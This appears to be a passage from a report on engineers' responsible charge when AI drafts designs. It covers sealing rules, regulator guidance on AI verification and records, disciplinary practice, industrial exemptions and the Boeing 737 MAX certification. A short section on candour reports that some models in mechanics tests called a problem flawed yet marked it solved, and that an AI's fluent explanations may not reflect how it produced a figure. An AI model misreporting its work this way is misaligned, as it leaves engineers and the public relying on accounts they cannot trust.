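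An engineer's prompts to an AI can control many of the engineering decisions in a design or almost none. Suppose an engineer asks an AI for a 30-metre steel footbridge and then types "make it cheaper" ten times. The AI selects the type of bridge, the loads and the foundations, so the engineer has directed almost nothing except the price. Another engineer writes down the load cases, chooses the design standard, and asks for three types of bridge. This engineer rejects one because its foundations would sit in soft ground, then asks why a diagonal member in another is so light and has the AI change it. The second engineer's work looks much more like developing a design.

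Case 24-2 supports this reading. The board wrote that an engineer using AI responsibly sets guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenges the AI's recommendations, and makes sure the results are understood before accepting them. If those steps could never count as involvement, an engineer could not use AI for design and keep responsible charge, and the board would have had no reason to call using AI for the plans acceptable in itself.

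An AI can produce a complete design before the engineer has had a chance to direct it. The engineer can prevent this by making the AI stop after it lists its assumptions, after it compares the options, and after the analysis. The engineer still needs an independent list of load cases, since an AI that has overlooked one won't include it among its assumptions.

I think reviewing a complete AI draft counts as taking part in its development only if the engineer can realistically reopen the basic choices. One could argue that such a review always counts, because everything an AI produces is work in progress until somebody seals it. But if the drawings arrive the afternoon before the client's deadline, the engineer has time to correct a dimension and probably not to replace a truss with an arch.

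It is also unclear whether an AI counts as one of the "others" whom NSPE allows to make engineering decisions under an engineer's direction and control. NSPE presumably meant people. If an AI counts, an engineer can delegate decisions to it under supervision. If it is only a tool, the engineer must personally make every engineering decision, and no qualified person has made any decisions the AI made without the engineer noticing. Regulators can avoid the question by applying the same tests either way, as *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026) does for North Carolina.

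### The engineering intern

The ethics board in Case 24-2 compares directing an AI to directing an engineering intern, a graduate who works under a licensed engineer. A former member of North Carolina's licensing board wrote ten questions to help engineers judge whether they are in responsible charge of someone's work. The questions, reproduced in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge* (Tripp, 2024), are a convenient way to test the ethics board's comparison.

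Most of the requirements for responsible charge are easy to apply to an AI. The engineer can set the criteria, require changes, stay involved from start to finish, and spend enough time on the work to understand its details. An AI is also easier to contact than an intern because it is available at any hour. The State of Georgia requires engineers to interact daily with unregistered people who prepare plans, and an engineer could easily do the same with an AI. But daily contact is weak evidence of responsible charge, because the conversations could be entirely about formatting.

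Two of the ten questions are much harder. One is whether the engineer knows the capabilities and methods of whoever does the work, and the other is whether the engineer trained them. After supervising an intern for a year, an engineer might know, for example, that the intern is careful with steel but tends to forget wind loads. An engineer can also learn an AI's habits, but they may change with the next update. An intern who has been embarrassed by missing a load case will probably look for it next time, whereas an AI may leave it out again on the next project unless somebody adds the correction to its instructions.

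Interns and AI also differ in candour. An honest intern will admit to having guessed a number when a supervisor asks where it came from. An AI can answer the same question fluently, but its explanation may not describe how it produced the number. In Yang and Wang's mechanics tests, some models stated that a problem was flawed and still marked it as solved. Some interns hide mistakes because they are ashamed of them, but their hesitation can show a supervisor what to check.

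An intern also has a career at stake, and could lose the job and perhaps any prospect of a licence for inventing a soil test result. That gives the intern a reason to be careful even when nobody is watching. The AI has no prospect of a licence to lose. Its developer has a reputation to protect, but may never hear about one bad footbridge.

The comparison therefore shows that the engineer should give direction and check the result, but it is a less reliable guide to how much the engineer may trust the system. In Case 24-2, the board asks for "at least the same level of scrutiny" as for human work. The same level is probably too little for a system the engineer has used for two weeks.

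### Conventional analysis software

Engineers have relied for decades on programs that solve equations that would be tedious to solve by hand. An engineer typically enters a bridge's shape, supports, materials and loads into a conventional structural analysis program, which calculates forces and movements. Most engineers who use such a program couldn't explain every step inside it, but they can still be in responsible charge because they chose the inputs and can test the outputs, for example by checking that the forces at the supports add up to the total load.

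These programs also normally give the same result for the same inputs, so an engineer who has tested a version on known problems has some reason to trust it on similar ones. A generative AI may give two different designs for the same request. More importantly, it can make choices that engineers used to make before the calculation, such as which loads to consider. In the footbridge example, a conventional program would not have warned the engineer about the missing combination of crowd and wind either, but the engineer would have had to enter the load cases and might have thought of it then.

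An AI that converts an engineer's finished calculations into drawings is close to the drafting systems that the ethics board approved in 1990, but the same AI does the work of an intern or a colleague when it chooses the structural system. A firm should therefore decide how closely to supervise the AI based on the task rather than the product's name.

### Drafting tests on a house

Until recently, an engineer supervising an AI in this way would have needed more time to repair its drawings than to make new ones. In *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*, the architect Gallagher tested how far this had changed by October 2026. He gave AI models his concept for a house and had them produce sets of construction drawings. The models generated the drawings directly, without existing computer-aided design software.

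None of the models released before September could draw the floor plans without significant errors in the basic layout. Opus 5.5, which came out on September 22, was the only one to draw the roof's two different slopes correctly, though its first draft had errors along the roof's edges. Gallagher gave it written comments and two rounds of marked-up drawings, as a senior architect does for junior staff, and the AI made the corrections. He found the process "surprisingly routine" and many of the flaws similar to those in the work of a talented but inexperienced person.

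Gallagher gave the best model the most feedback and the worst ones none, because he wanted to see how useful they would be in a real practice. The models therefore weren't compared on equal terms, and the test is better evidence of how supervised drafting works than of what a model can do alone. The test also involved a house, where an architect can see that a roof is the wrong shape, but a missing load case isn't visible in a drawing.

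His experience supports the intern comparison as far as direction is concerned, since the model responded to corrections much as a junior colleague would. It also shows how quickly an engineer's knowledge of AI can go out of date, because someone who had learned in August what these models could draw would have been wrong by October.

### The engineer who recalculates everything

Suppose an AI designs a footbridge overnight, with no engineer involved. In the morning a licensed engineer starts work on it, repeats every calculation, finds them all correct, and seals the drawings a week later.

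Savino and Smith (2005) describe the closest precedent, which does not involve AI. A client asked an engineer to review another firm's plans and seal them if he approved. The engineer checked all the calculations and found them accurate. The American Society of Civil Engineers decided that he had not broken its code of ethics, because he had reviewed the plans carefully and had not claimed the drawings as his own. His state licensing board still found that he had violated the state's rules, which let engineers seal only work they had prepared or supervised, however well they had checked it.

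Other states may be more lenient. In Alabama, a seal can also mean that the engineer has sufficiently reviewed the document, according to the Alabama Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Opinion 2016 Sealing of AV Drawings* (2020). According to NSPE's *Equipment Design Certification*, some state boards accept seals on documents that an engineer has "critically examined and evaluated". California lets an engineer take over a project when the original engineer is unavailable, provided the new engineer exercises the required control, takes responsibility for the decisions and can answer questions about them. That provision covers taking over from a human, but it shows that an engineer can join a project late and still be in responsible charge.

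The strict rule makes it harder to run a business selling seals for other people's plans. If checking a finished plan were enough, a seller could always claim to have done it. The rule also involves a qualified person while the main choices are still open, whereas recalculating the AI's numbers confirms only that the bridge can carry the loads the AI considered. It may still seem perverse to punish the engineer who recalculated everything when a colleague who attended every design meeting and checked very little might pass, since a complete recalculation surely protects the public better than attendance does.

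The engineer could better spend that week treating the AI's design as a proposal: setting the load cases independently, reconsidering the type of bridge and the foundations, changing any choices that proved unsound, and recording the reasons. In California, this would be a good basis for claiming responsible charge. In the state that Savino and Smith describe, the engineer should ask the licensing board before sealing anything, or direct the AI from the start next time.

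### The engineer who can't explain one result

Suppose an engineer has directed every stage of a bridge's design but still can't make sense of one result. The AI's analysis shows that a brace near the end of the bridge is in tension, but the engineer expected compression. The calculations look tidy, and the AI's explanation is plausible but hard to follow.

Engineers in responsible charge need to be able to explain why the AI's numbers are right. They can't be required to explain how it arrived at every number, since they can't do that for ordinary software either. If the AI reports unexpected tension in a brace, for example, the engineer might confirm it with a separate analysis and work out that a stiff support is pulling on the brace. The engineer could then answer a licensing board's questions about the result without knowing anything about the AI's internal workings.

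If the engineer still doesn't understand the result, he or she faces the temptation, described by the ethics board in Case 90-6, to accept a solution because the system has been right before. California's rule requires answers detailed enough to leave "little question" about the engineer's technical knowledge, and "the AI has been reliable so far" would not meet it. Having directed the rest of the project doesn't help, because the bridge might not stand without the brace. The engineer could replace the brace with an arrangement he or she understands. If the matter is outside the engineer's field, a specialist could take charge of that part. North Carolina lets two or more professionals seal the same drawings if a note under each seal states what each is responsible for.

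A gap in the engineer's understanding matters more when an error could do more harm. Not knowing why a paint colour was chosen is harmless, but an unexplained force in a main support is a good reason to withhold the seal.

### The engineer who seals 200 designs a week

An engineer who seals 200 AI-generated designs in a 40-hour week has at most 12 minutes to review each one. At two hours each, the reviews would take 400 hours, a full week's work for ten engineers.

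The chief engineer in Case 86-2 was in a stronger position. He helped set the concept and requirements for each project, reviewed progress, and answered technical questions, and some of the people who prepared the plans were also licensed. The ethics board still found it unethical for him to seal plans he had not checked in detail. Even under the more lenient standard of Case 90-6, a 12-minute review of a new footbridge is unlikely to count as "some detail".

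Even if the AI is far more accurate than the chief engineer's staff were, a low error rate isn't enough to justify a very large number of seals. Suppose, using invented rates, that the AI makes a dangerous error in 1 design out of 1,000 and the 12-minute reviews catch half of these errors. At 200 designs a week for 50 weeks, the AI would make about ten dangerous errors a year, and about five dangerous designs would go out under one engineer's seal.

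Suppose instead that the 200 designs are nearly identical garden retaining walls, all based on a standard design that the engineer spent months developing with the AI. The engineer has already made the main decisions about materials, drainage, and the range of heights and soils the design suits. Twelve minutes might then be enough to confirm that a wall is within those limits. The engineer would have to reject any wall outside them, and somebody would have to measure the soil instead of letting the AI assume it.

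Records would show which kind of practice this was. The North Carolina licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) calls for records that support the engineer's claim of responsible charge. An AI could easily fill 200 folders a week with calculations and review notes, so to prove responsible charge the engineer would need evidence of his or her own decisions, such as the limits set for the standard wall, the sites rejected and the reasons for each exception.

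## What engineering regulators require when AI is used

Several engineering bodies have published advice on what engineers should check and record when AI does part of their work. They agree that the engineer is responsible, but differ on how much an engineer must be able to prove and whether the client needs to know about the AI.

After questions from engineers and surveyors, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors issued a short letter, *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024). The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved its AI guidelines in July 2025, and NCEES, the council of US licensing boards, adopted Position Statement 6.10 the same year. The most detailed text is the *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) from PEGNL, which licenses engineers and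 geoscientists in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (Cortis, Edman and colleagues, July 2026) gives the view of Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering associations.

### The texts compared

All five texts hold engineers responsible for AI-assisted work. North Carolina's board does so "regardless of the degree of AI assistance", and Cortis and colleagues add that engineers cannot delegate this responsibility to a tool. PEGNL also requires firms to decide which AI tools their staff may use, audit those tools regularly and train the people who use them.

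| | What to verify | What to record | What to tell the client | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | That outputs are complete, accurate and consistent with accepted principles | Nothing specific to AI | Nothing specific to AI | Advice on rules that already bind |
| North Carolina | Inputs and outputs, which the engineer must be able to reproduce without AI | Inputs, outputs, methods, tool assessments and validation | Nothing specific to AI | Guidelines for meeting a binding rule |
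| NCEES 6.10 | Outputs, through independent checks | Methods, data sources and assumptions | Nothing specific to AI | No, unless a state adopts it |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | The tool and its outputs | Tool and version, AI's role, validation steps and sources | AI use that materially affects the work | Breaches can lead to discipline |
| Engineers Europe | Outputs, in proportion to risk | AI use, especially where it influences technical decisions | No explicit duty | No |

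Texas's board asks engineers to confirm that an AI's output is complete as well as accurate. That matters for the footbridge, because the calculations could all be correct and still leave out a load case.

North Carolina's board goes further and requires engineers to be able to reproduce the output "independently from any AI program". A strict reading would rule out some of the best uses of AI. For example, if an AI tries 50,000 arrangements of a footbridge's steelwork and proposes the lightest, an engineer can check that this arrangement is strong enough but couldn't repeat the search by hand. A more workable reading is that the engineer must be able to work out the results that matter for safety, such as the force in each member, without the AI. The guidelines require engineers to be able to reproduce results, which doesn't necessarily mean redoing every calculation on every job.

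Cortis and colleagues recommend more checking where an error could do more harm. If AI only improves the wording of a report, a basic review is enough. If it drafts a technical summary, a competent engineer should check the summary against known data, calculations or standards. If it influences design decisions or formal approval, they recommend formal verification and validation, traceable sources and an independent review. Verification checks whether the work is correct, and validation checks whether it suits its purpose. For example, a footbridge calculation could be correct for a quiet park path but unsuitable for a bridge outside a stadium.

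This approach depends on someone judging the risk correctly. An AI's summary of a soil report could be as dangerous as a wrong calculation if it leaves out the sentence about soft ground and the designer reads only the summary, even though summarizing might seem to be a medium-risk task.

Engineering boards' guidance on AI is not always binding. In *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent its licensees Position Statement 6.10 but told them that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule. The statement recommends that state boards write their own guidelines or rules. Texas's board decided that it didn't need any, because its existing rules already cover AI. It has a point, since sealing an AI's unchecked drawing breaks the same rule as sealing an intern's unchecked drawing.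 But the existing rules don't explain how to check an AI's work sufficiently, which is probably what the engineers who wrote to the board wanted to know.

PEGNL warns that ignoring its guideline could lead to discipline. It also notes that only the courts can decide legal liability, and how they use such guidance as evidence is a separate matter.

### Testing a tool before relying on it

PEGNL requires engineers to take reasonable steps to verify that an AI tool works for the job. They must test it on problems with known answers from the relevant field, see how its answers change when the inputs change, look for conditions in which it fails, and document the results. For a footbridge tool, an engineer might widen the deck and check that the forces in the main beams go up.

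The guideline doesn't say how many problems are enough, and a small test can be misleading. A tool that gets one problem in ten wrong still has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of answering 20 problems in a row correctly. A language model's training data may also include a textbook's solutions, so the model could reproduce an answer without being able to solve a similar problem. The engineer can reduce this risk by changing the spans, supports and loads and working out the new answers separately.

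Some requirements on the same list have little to do with whether a tool gives correct answers. They include compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI, and with a Canadian standard on accessible and equitable AI. An engineer could meet both standards without knowing whether the tool can calculate a wind load correctly.

The evidence PEGNL expects depends on who built the tool. An engineer who uses a custom or in-house model must be able to show where its data came from, how the data was selected, how the data and outputs were checked, and how a qualified professional reviewed the results.

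Engineers usually can't trace the training data of a commercial language model, because developers rarely disclose it. They must instead show that the supplier is reputable and has published the model's limitations, and that the model suits the work. If the system looks up documents before it answers, engineers must also record those documents and assess their quality, since a model could calculate a footbridge's loads correctly but use an outdated edition of the building code.

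Engineers who use commercial models must review the outputs more thoroughly and verify them independently to make up for what they can't see. The guideline also tells engineers to ensure that any AI tool they use relies on complete and representative data. For most commercial models, only the developer could confirm this, so engineers have to rely on the extra checks instead.

### Whether more checking can replace visibility

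The reasoning behind this rule works well when an engineer can test a result without knowing how the AI produced it. For example, the forces on a beam must balance whether a graduate, an in-house model or a commercial chatbot calculated them. If the engineer calculates them separately and gets the same answer, it hardly matters that nobody can inspect the AI's training data.

An engineer's check of AI output works less well for omissions. An engineer who knew that a model had learned only from road bridges would look closely at crowd loading. Without that information, they have to look for every kind of mistake. Their own list of load cases will help, but it may leave out the same unusual combination that the AI missed.

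Extra review by the same person may also add little. The experiments on automation bias found that even trained experts accept wrong suggestions, and a second reading by someone who has already accepted one isn't independent. PEGNL weakens its own requirement by allowing engineers to verify outputs with "traditional methods or professional judgment". A separate calculation would satisfy this, but an experienced engineer could arguably also satisfy it by reading the drawings and deciding they looked right.

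Checking the AI's work also takes time. Suppose an engineer needs 40 hours to design a footbridge without AI. With AI, the design takes 4 hours and a separate calculation of the main forces takes another 16, so the firm saves 20 hours. If the AI is so opaque that the engineer has to redo the whole design to trust it, the job takes 44 hours, 4 more than without AI. The engineer can still follow the rule in that case, but doing so removes the reason for using the tool. In practice, the rule should lead engineers to use commercial models where answers are much easier to check than to produce.

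Visibility is also a poor measure of how much checking a tool needs. A firm may know all 300 old designs it used to train its own model, yet not know why the model chose a particular truss. The model might also be less accurate than a commercial one. The possible harm seems a better starting point, as Cortis and colleagues propose, with more checking for tools the engineer has not tested well. PEGNL partly does this by requiring safeguards, such as manual checks, for high-risk work, including structural design.

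### Why the software can't take the blame

Under PEGNL's guideline, engineers cannot blame software for their results or use it as a defence in disciplinary proceedings. The engineer who sealed the footbridge could not answer a complaint by saying the AI left out the load case.

When a complaint involves AI, PEGNL's Complaints Authorization Committee considers how the engineer chose and verified the tool, oversaw the work and reported the AI's role, so an AI error doesn't automatically make the engineer guilty. Engineers can't defend themselves by blaming the software, but they might have a defence if they can show that they did everything a competent engineer would do to catch the error, such as testing the tool, listing the load cases separately and recalculating the main forces.

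The guideline therefore requires engineers to keep auditable records of the specific tool (including its version and source), what the AI did, how they validated the results, and the references they used. Recording the version could be awkward if a supplier updates a commercial model without telling its customers. The engineer could at least record the date and save the output, so that an investigator can see what the AI produced even if nobody can run the same model again.

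### Telling the client

PEGNL requires engineers to disclose AI use to clients, regulators or other stakeholders when it materially influences a deliverable. Engineers must also tell clients when AI influences a project's outcome, timetable or cost, so that clients can give informed consent. The Texas and North Carolina boards and NCEES impose no such duty in their texts on AI. In Case 24-2, NSPE's ethics board left disclosure to the contract and the engineer's judgement.

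Newfoundland's disclosure rule uses the word "materially", but it covers more than changes to the design. If AI halves the time needed to produce a set of drawings, the engineer has to tell the client even if the design is the same. Another passage requires every report or professional document that involved AI to refer to the tools, sources and verification steps. An engineer who used AI only to correct the grammar of a soil report might have nothing material to disclose, but would apparently still have to name the tool in the report.

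Disclosure lets the client ask about checks, and it alerts another engineer reviewing the design to look for the kinds of error that AI makes. One objection draws on the ethics board's comparison of AI with spreadsheets, since nobody credits a spreadsheet. Another is that if nearly every document involves some AI, disclosure will become a standard footer that nobody reads.

Both objections are weaker if the disclosure is specific. A client learns almost nothing from "This document may contain AI-generated content", but a reviewer who reads "AI proposed the load cases, and the engineer compared them with a separate list" knows what to check. A regulator could require this kind of note when AI makes an engineering choice, such as the type of foundation, but not when it is used for grammar or formatting.

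Engineers may have to tell clients they are using AI even where no rule requires disclosure. Texas's board expects engineers to find out how AI software uses and stores data so that they can keep client information confidential. If a tool keeps the site data an engineer uploads, the engineer may need the client's permission before uploading it, and asking would reveal the use of AI.

### No AI rule among the 2026 motions

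Position Statement 6.10 could have led to a model rule that states could copy, but none of the 96 motions in NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) proposes a rule on AI. Delegates could add motions until the morning of August 20, but nothing suggests that anyone added an AI rule. The announcement from NCEES (2026) after the meeting reports only elections.

NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) shows that its law enforcement committee could have proposed a rule on AI use, since its job was to decide whether the model rules of professional conduct were adequate. The committee recommended a change only to the duty to report other people's violations. Its work on AI that year was a webinar on the available technology and how investigators could use it.

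Fraudulent seals were a more urgent concern. State boards had reported more cases of people selling engineering work online under fake seals or seals stolen from real engineers. NCEES's motions included clearer definitions of seals and digital signatures. A secure digital seal would help prove who approved a drawing, but not whether that person had checked the AI's work.

A model rule on AI would take years to reach most engineers. Under the procedure in force before the meeting, when delegates approved a change to the model rules proposed by most committees, it went to a drafting committee and then needed another vote. A rule first proposed in August 2027 might not pass until August 2028, and each state would still have to adopt it. By then the AI tools it described could be several versions out of date, which is a good argument for rules about checking and records rather than particular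 technologies.

In the June 2026 issue of NCEES's newsletter, *Licensure Exchange*, Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, discusses how boards should judge AI use in a complaint. Cornett compares AI to a chainsaw, which is useful with a guard and dangerous without one. Cornett argues that investigators should ask not only whether the engineer used AI, but also whether it was the right tool, whether it was used properly and with enough oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the output.

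The article proposes no rule, and Cornett expects inconsistent guidance for investigators until the law settles. The questions about the tool and the oversight are more useful than the question of whether the engineer accepted responsibility, because records and tests can help answer them. Any engineer who seals a drawing has accepted responsibility for it, even without looking at it. Cornett also suggests that firms and boards first use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and summaries, to gain experience before using it for anything that needs a seal.

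### How a complaint would proceed

Suppose another engineer notices the missing load case in the sealed footbridge drawings and complains to the licensing board. An Oklahoma case shows what might follow, although it involved a misused seal rather than AI. According to the State of Oklahoma, an engineer complained in June 2025 that a former employer had used his seal on plans he had neither prepared nor authorised. Board staff asked the firm for information ten days later and then telephoned, but the firm ignored them. It also ignored subpoenas for documents that the board issued in September. After a hearing in January 2026, the board concluded that the firm and its manager had offered or performed engineering work without a current licence.

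Disciplinary procedures vary by jurisdiction. In Florida, a panel first decides whether there is probable cause, and an administrative law judge may then review the case, as in the forgery case in ENR's *Florida Board*. The accused can appeal. In Newfoundland and Labrador, PEGNL's complaints committee first decides whether there is enough evidence of conduct that deserves a sanction.

Boards can impose a wide range of sanctions. In May 2026 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors formally reprimanded an engineer who had failed to report a criminal conviction, and required him to take an ethics course. The Maryland Department of Labor's *Disciplinary Actions* lists fines of $300 and $600 for sealing work with a lapsed licence. The Oklahoma Attorney General's *Attorney General Opinion 2026-14A* (2026) describes an earlier case that ended in fines of $5,000 each for a firm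 and its manager. At the severe end, the Wyoming Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Finalized Disciplinary Actions* (2025) lists an engineer who surrendered a licence.

Most of these cases involved paperwork or licensing offences, so they are a poor guide to the penalty for sealing a dangerous AI design. Even a small penalty in one state can affect an engineer in another. The State of Oregon's *Disciplinary Actions* includes a case against someone who failed to report discipline in Idaho within 45 days.

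No published decision appears to have disciplined an engineer over the use of AI. Case 24-2 is only an ethics opinion, and NSPE can't take away anyone's licence. Lawyers have already faced disciplinary cases over AI. News From The States (2026) reports that one received a reprimand for AI-fabricated information in a court filing. It also describes a 2025 Iowa case in which a disciplinary board accused a former lawyer of citing an "imaginary" case while trying to win back his licence.

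The difference probably has more to do with how easily errors are detected than with how carefully engineers use AI. A judge or opposing lawyer can find within minutes that a cited case doesn't exist. Nobody has the same reason to search a footbridge's calculations for a missing load case. A board could also discipline an engineer for negligence, or for sealing work without responsible charge, and never mention that AI had produced the drawings.

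The first disciplinary case involving AI may set little precedent. The Wyoming Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors states that its earlier decisions don't bind it and that no single case establishes its policy. Engineers will learn more from a decision if the board explains which checks were missing instead of publishing only the engineer's name and fine.

### What the footbridge engineer should be able to produce

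No single regulator requires all of the following records, but an engineer who had them could answer most questions under any of the five texts:

1. The site information given to the AI, including ground conditions, expected crowds and wind, with its sources and the name of whoever verified it.
2. The AI tool's name, supplier and version, the date of use, its known limitations, and the reasons for thinking it suitable for footbridges.
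3. The results of tests on problems with known answers, including the ones it got wrong.
4. The engineer's own list of load cases, dated before the AI produced its draft.
5. The prompts, the AI's original output and any documents it looked up, including the edition of the building code.
6. A separate calculation of the main forces, with its method and assumptions, and an explanation of any differences from the AI's results.
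7. The choices that the engineer accepted, changed or rejected, with reasons.
8. The name of anyone who reviewed the design independently, and what that person checked.
9. What the engineer told the client about the AI, and any permission to share the client's data with it.

An investigator could compare the engineer's list of load cases with the AI's original output. If the engineer listed a crowd in high wind but the AI did not, the engineer had the information needed to catch the mistake and failed to use it. If both left it out, the investigator would ask whether a competent engineer would have included it. If the engineer has no list, the investigator may reasonably suspect that the AI chose the load cases and nobody questioned them. Honest records can therefore hurt the engineer who keeps them, so regulators should be careful not to treat an engineer with no records more leniently.

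The engineer could not create all these records during a two-hour review, because some must exist before the AI starts work and testing the tool may take far longer than reviewing one bridge. If the tests take 40 hours and the firm uses the same version for 100 designs, testing adds 24 minutes to each design. If the supplier replaces the model after ten designs and the firm repeats every test, testing adds four hours to each, twice the length of the review. Only the firm can spread that time across its projects, and it also decides which tool to buy and how long each engineer has for a review.

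## Where a company or a delegated signatory answers instead

In much of engineering, the firm already answers for the work, because the law doesn't require a licensed engineer to approve it. Most Americans who design cars, aircraft and industrial machinery have no statutory licence and never seal a drawing, even though these products can kill people. Their employers approve the work, sometimes through employees to whom a regulator has delegated authority.

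### The industrial exemption

Most US states exempt engineers from licensing if they work on their employer's own products. Florida's exemption, for example, covers full-time employees who design or service the goods their company manufactures. California's extends to utilities and research companies but excludes civil engineering, so it covers a crane manufacturer's engineers but not engineers who design footbridges.

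Defenders of the exemption usually argue that a manufacturer has to pay if its product injures somebody, and can test the product before selling thousands of copies, whereas a client who commissions a footbridge gets a single untested one. Exempt products may also need a regulator's approval, as aircraft do.

But the exemption means that nobody has to be in responsible charge of the design. A licensing board has no licence to revoke if the design is dangerous, and an employee who thinks it is dangerous can't stop it by withholding a seal.

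Massachusetts had a similar exemption for utilities, so the law did not require a licensed engineer to review Columbia Gas's plan for replacing an old iron gas main in September 2018. The plan didn't mention the lines that measured pressure in the old main. When workers disconnected that main, the measured pressure fell, and the control equipment responded by letting too much gas into the new pipes. The fires and explosions killed one person and injured more than 20. A licensed engineer might also have missed the lines, since the plan omitted them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) urged the state to require a licensed engineer's seal on such plans, and Massachusetts changed its law within months. Columbia Gas pleaded guilty to a federal crime and paid a $53 million fine.

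The exemption also covers AI developers. In California, a company that sells a structural design tool can have unlicensed employees build it, because the tool is the company's product. Unlike the engineer who seals the footbridge, the developers whose software left out the load case do not need a licence.

### Approving aircraft designs for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough staff to check every calculation behind a new aircraft, so it delegates some of the checking. One way is to appoint individual engineers as designees. An engineer applies, and the FAA decides which subjects, such as structures or engines, the appointment covers. The designee examines the technical data and signs a form stating that the data comply with specified airworthiness rules. Some designees are independent consultants, while others work for the manufacturer. The FAA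 can end an appointment at any time.

The FAA can also delegate to a company through Organization Designation Authorization. The company sets up a unit under procedures that the FAA has approved, and the unit's members make findings of compliance on the FAA's behalf. For years the company chose these members. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the members selected by companies that design aircraft. The FAA can withdraw authority from a single member or from the whole company.

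The delegation rules contain nothing specific to AI. A designee who used AI to check a stress analysis would sign the same statement as one who checked it by hand. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), a plan, not a rule, favours treating AI as a tool and leaving responsibility with people.

### Releasing an aircraft after maintenance

In Europe, an engineer needs two permissions to release an airliner after maintenance. The national aviation authority licenses the engineer for certain kinds of work once they have passed examinations and gained practical experience. The maintenance company then assesses the engineer and authorises them to sign for particular aircraft and tasks.

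When the work is finished, the engineer signs a certificate of release to service on the company's behalf. It certifies that the company has properly done the work ordered and knows of nothing that would endanger the flight. It doesn't certify the aircraft's design. The company can withdraw the engineer's authorisation, and the authority can suspend or revoke the licence.

The difference matters when an engineer refuses to sign. A maintenance engineer who loses a job over a refusal keeps the licence and can use it at another company, whereas a member of a manufacturer's delegated unit loses the authority to sign along with the job.

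Europe's maintenance rules don't set special conditions for AI either. If an AI examines photographs of engine blades and reports no cracks, the engineer still signs for the aircraft, not just for having read the report. This is true however the company meets EASA's proposed rule on AI tools.

### Certifying a batch of medicine

An EU medicines manufacturer must always have at least one Qualified Person available. The company appoints this person, but EU law sets minimum qualifications, normally a degree in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or biology and at least two years of relevant experience. National regulators check that the person has these qualifications.

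Before a batch of medicine goes on sale, the Qualified Person certifies that the company made and tested it according to the law and its marketing authorisation, which sets out what the product must contain and how to make it. Nobody can watch every step, so the Qualified Person may rely on audits, laboratory results and colleagues' work, but they can't delegate the certification. The company can replace the Qualified Person, and a member state can suspend one who faces proceedings for neglecting these duties.

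The medicines rules restrict AI the most. Under draft Annex 22, a Qualified Person presumably couldn't rely on a chatbot's summary of a batch's test results. The two aviation regimes give the company and the signatory more choice of tools.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS was conventional automation. Engineers had written its rules instead of training it on data, so they could have traced exactly what it would do with a false reading.

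The original version of MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and needed signals from two kinds of sensor. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds. The new version could move the tail's stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and a reading from one sensor could set it off. If the pilots corrected the movement and the false reading continued, MCAS could act again.

By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, so Boeing's delegated representatives were in a good position to question the change to MCAS. One asked colleagues in 2015 whether a single sensor failure could cause trouble. But the design went ahead, and FAA officials did not fully understand how powerful MCAS had become.

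The approval also relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and counteract it within seconds. The NTSB found that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the failed sensor that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore didn't face the other warnings that a failed sensor sets off. As with the footbridge's missing load case, each part of the test could be correct even though the test left out something important.

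Boeing had contrary evidence from a 2012 simulator session, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic. A congressional committee reported in 2020 that some of Boeing's delegated representatives knew about this and did not tell the FAA. It also described a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the representatives who responded had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing decided the representatives' pay and promotions even though they acted for the FAA.

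Federal prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. They accused him of misleading FAA officials about MCAS, which led the officials to leave it out of pilots' training requirements. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. Forkner had neither designed MCAS nor certified it as safe. Prosecutors charged none of the engineers who designed it, the representatives who approved it or the executives who set the schedule.

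Boeing itself avoided a trial. In January 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to defer prosecution for conspiring to defraud the FAA. Less than a tenth of the money was a criminal fine, and most of the money went to airlines as compensation. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. The government made a new agreement with Boeing that didn't require a guilty plea. In November 2025 the same judge dismissed the case at the government's request, though he doubted that this served the public interest.

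Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million to settle civil charges that his public statements after the crashes had misled investors. The charges did not concern his management of the design.

The 2020 law that gave the FAA a say over delegated staff also penalises supervisors at large aircraft makers who interfere with those staff. Penalising supervisors addresses the pressure more directly than punishing a representative who gives in to it. But the penalty depends on someone reporting the interference, which nearly a third of those surveyed had been afraid to do.

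### Answering for a system instead of each output

Financial regulators face a harder version of the FAA's staffing problem, because an AI system may make more decisions in a day than a bank could check in a month. In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, questioned keeping a human in the loop as a way to govern AI. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that they thought retaining overall accountability was more important.

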